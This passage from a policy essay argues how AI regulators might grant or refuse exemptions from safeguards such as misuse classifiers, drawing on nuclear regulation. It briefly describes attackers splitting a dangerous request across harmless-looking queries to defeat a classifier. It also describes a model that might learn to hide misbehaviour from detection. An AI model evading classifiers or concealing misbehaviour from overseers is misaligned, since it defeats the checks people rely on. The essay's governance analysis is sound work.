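Whether the application passes also depends on the starting figure, which is invented. If it were 1 in 100,000, the middle estimate would be an increase of 4.2 in a million and the application would fail. The trial can't provide the starting figure because it left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues also warn that their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate, since AI models and people's skill in using them are changing.

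The trial gives good reason not to assume that a model with high scores on biology tests will enable beginners to do a virologist's work. In 2025 it would have been a fair argument against an expensive new rule based on test scores alone, but it could not have justified removing an existing classifier, especially one on a newer model.

It also shows how far expert forecasts can be from the result. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes filling gaps in the data with structured expert judgement of this kind. Here the experts overestimated the effect of AI, so a regulator who relied on them would have been too strict. Another group could just as easily underestimate the effect.

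### Why not refuse every exemption?

Fixed rules for AI could become outdated quickly. AEI favours mandatory transparency as a starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Singer and colleagues describe a dilemma for governments, which may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early and may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. The NRC's original hydrogen rule, which outlasted its main assumption by more than 20 years, shows the danger of acting too early.

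An AI rule might require a classifier that reads each request separately. If attackers learned to spread a dangerous question across 20 harmless-looking requests, the classifier would become nearly useless, and a developer with a better method should be able to use that instead. The developer would only have to show that the replacement worked at least as well, which is easier than calculating the total risk. Jackson and colleagues point out that two risk models can disagree widely about expected damage and still rank possible safeguards in the same order. Risk estimates may therefore be good enough to justify replacing a safeguard even when they are too fragile to justify removing it.

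Risk estimates can also help a regulator decide where to tighten rules. In the cyberattack models, current AI increased risk most in simple phishing, where an attacker sends deceptive messages to steal money or passwords. That estimate could easily be wrong, but a regulator would lose little by using it to decide what to investigate first.

Existing risk models are also better suited to tightening rules than to relaxing them, because they cover only some of the ways things could go wrong. Participants in the workshop thought that many current methods in effect give a lower bound on risk. If the estimated risk from the scenarios analysts have counted already exceeds a tolerable level, the regulator has a reason to act. The NRC used PRA in much this way for the station blackout rule. The total risk could still be too high when the estimate is below that level, because the estimate leaves out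 some scenarios.

### Five rules for exemptions

If a legislature does allow developers to seek exemptions, the nuclear record suggests five rules:

1. The same test applies to adding a safeguard and to removing one.
2. Someone independent of the applicant makes the estimate.
3. Some core safeguards stay whatever the estimate.
4. A cap limits how far relaxations can accumulate.
5. The regulator monitors every exemption, and the safeguard returns automatically if conditions change.

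Applying the NRC's backfit rule in reverse would hold relaxations and tightenings to the same standard, but it could let through large relaxations that saved enough money. A better version would use one risk limit for both. A developer could remove a safeguard only by showing that even the high end of the estimated increase in risk was below the limit, and the regulator could impose one only by showing that even the low end of the estimated benefit was above it. The range in the classifier example includes the limit, so a developer could not remove an existing classifier and the regulator could not require a new one.

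The drawback of this rule is that requirements stay as they are when the evidence is poor. Where the law requires no safeguards, the rule would help to keep it that way. A legislature would have to set the first minimums by judgement, as the NRC's early rule-writers did, and apply the test only to later changes. The regulator would also need the power to start a case itself, because developers, like licensees, would propose mainly the changes that saved them money. Some might avoid risk modelling if it could lead to new requirements. Requiring them to do it would prevent that but could be expensive, and the NRC's staff gave up on a similar requirement for reactors because of the expense.

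At Davis-Besse, the NRC relied partly on the owner's figures. To make an estimate independent of the developer's figures, an AI evaluator would need access to the model without its safeguards, the developer's records of incidents, and enough computing power to run its own tests. It would also need the right to publish its conclusions without the developer's consent. OpenAI gave METR a version of Sol without its safeguards and told it about some internal incidents, but METR did not have an unrestricted right to publish. The experts at the workshop thought that no organisation should both advise a developer and audit it. Jackson and colleagues also suggest research into assigning evaluators at random, so that developers can't choose a lenient one.

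This would be expensive because AI developers release new models so often, and the workshop's participants already considered the field of AI evaluation short of resources. It would also give more outsiders access to valuable secrets. Delay might be the most serious drawback, since a review as slow as the NRC's review of flexible outage times at Vogtle could easily outlast the AI model. Independent analysts can also still overlook the same danger as the developer.

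*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. All five combine fixed guarantees against unacceptable events with probabilistic estimates of other risks. The paper recommends the same for AI, which would mean that some protections could not be trimmed because of a low risk estimate. It acknowledges that AI's opacity makes strong guarantees about a model's behaviour difficult, and so calls for research into provably safe systems.

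Until then, the core would have to consist mainly of measures around the model. These could include a tested way to shut it down, protection of its files against theft, logs of what it does, and prompt reports of incidents. Such measures could help even in an accident that nobody had predicted. They should also be easy to check. A duty to look for leaks, as in France, is easier to enforce than a ban on leaks, as at Davis-Besse. An inspector can likewise see whether a developer has kept six months of logs, while a rule to "maintain control" of a model would lead to disputes over whether the developer had complied.

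Some developers would have to pay for core measures that did not improve safety in their case, as reactor owners paid for recombiners. To limit the waste, the legislature could exempt small models from the start and review the core every few years for all developers at once. Companies would still lobby over what belonged in the core, but they would have to do so in public and could not weaken it through individual applications.

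**The total risk needs a cap.** Regulatory Guide 1.174 calls for tracking successive changes at each plant. That works reasonably well for reactors because the risks from separate plants mostly add up, but the risks from competing AI models overlap. Suppose three developers offer similar models, each with a classifier that blocks requests for help with ransomware. Criminals make 1,000 serious attempts a year, of which 5 per cent succeed without AI and 10 per cent with it. While all three classifiers are on, 50 attacks succeed. If one developer switches its classifier off, the criminals move to that model and 100 succeed. The second and third developers can then correctly show that switching theirs off would add no further attacks. Once all three are off, no single developer can prevent any attacks by turning its classifier back on.

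A cap on each developer's added risk would miss this. The regulator would have to judge every application as though all comparable developers were getting the same exemption. That would sometimes be unfair. If criminals could already get the same help from a foreign model, a domestic developer's classifier might be pointless, but the developer would still have to run it. A cap on calculated risk would also penalise developers who made their estimates more complete, as Ralph Beedle warned about a ceiling on CDF. The regulator could avoid that problem with a cruder cap that forbids a developer to drop more than one safeguard against the same threat, whatever the calculated risk.

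**Monitoring and automatic reversal.** The workshop's participants generally agreed that analysts should update a risk model whenever something important changes, not only on fixed dates. Their examples included the release of a much more capable AI model, a new kind of attack and the failure of a central assumption. The same events could end an exemption, and the developer would have to restore the safeguard before arguing its case. A sudden change in the records should also end the exemption, even if the recorded level stays below a fixed limit, as the leakage at Davis-Besse did.

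Developers would have to keep the old safeguard working, which would use up some of the savings. They would also have a reason to hide incidents that might end an exemption. Legal protection for prompt and honest reports, which the workshop also discussed, would help, but it could shield a careless company.

Even honest reports could mislead the regulator. METR found Sol's visible misbehaviour partly reassuring, as a sign that OpenAI could detect it, and said that much less of it in a later model might be more worrying, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. A year with few reported problems should therefore not be enough to extend an exemption. The regulator also cannot reverse every decision. If a developer publishes a model's files, anyone can copy them and run the model without safeguards, so the regulator has to judge an exemption for that model as permanent from the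 start.
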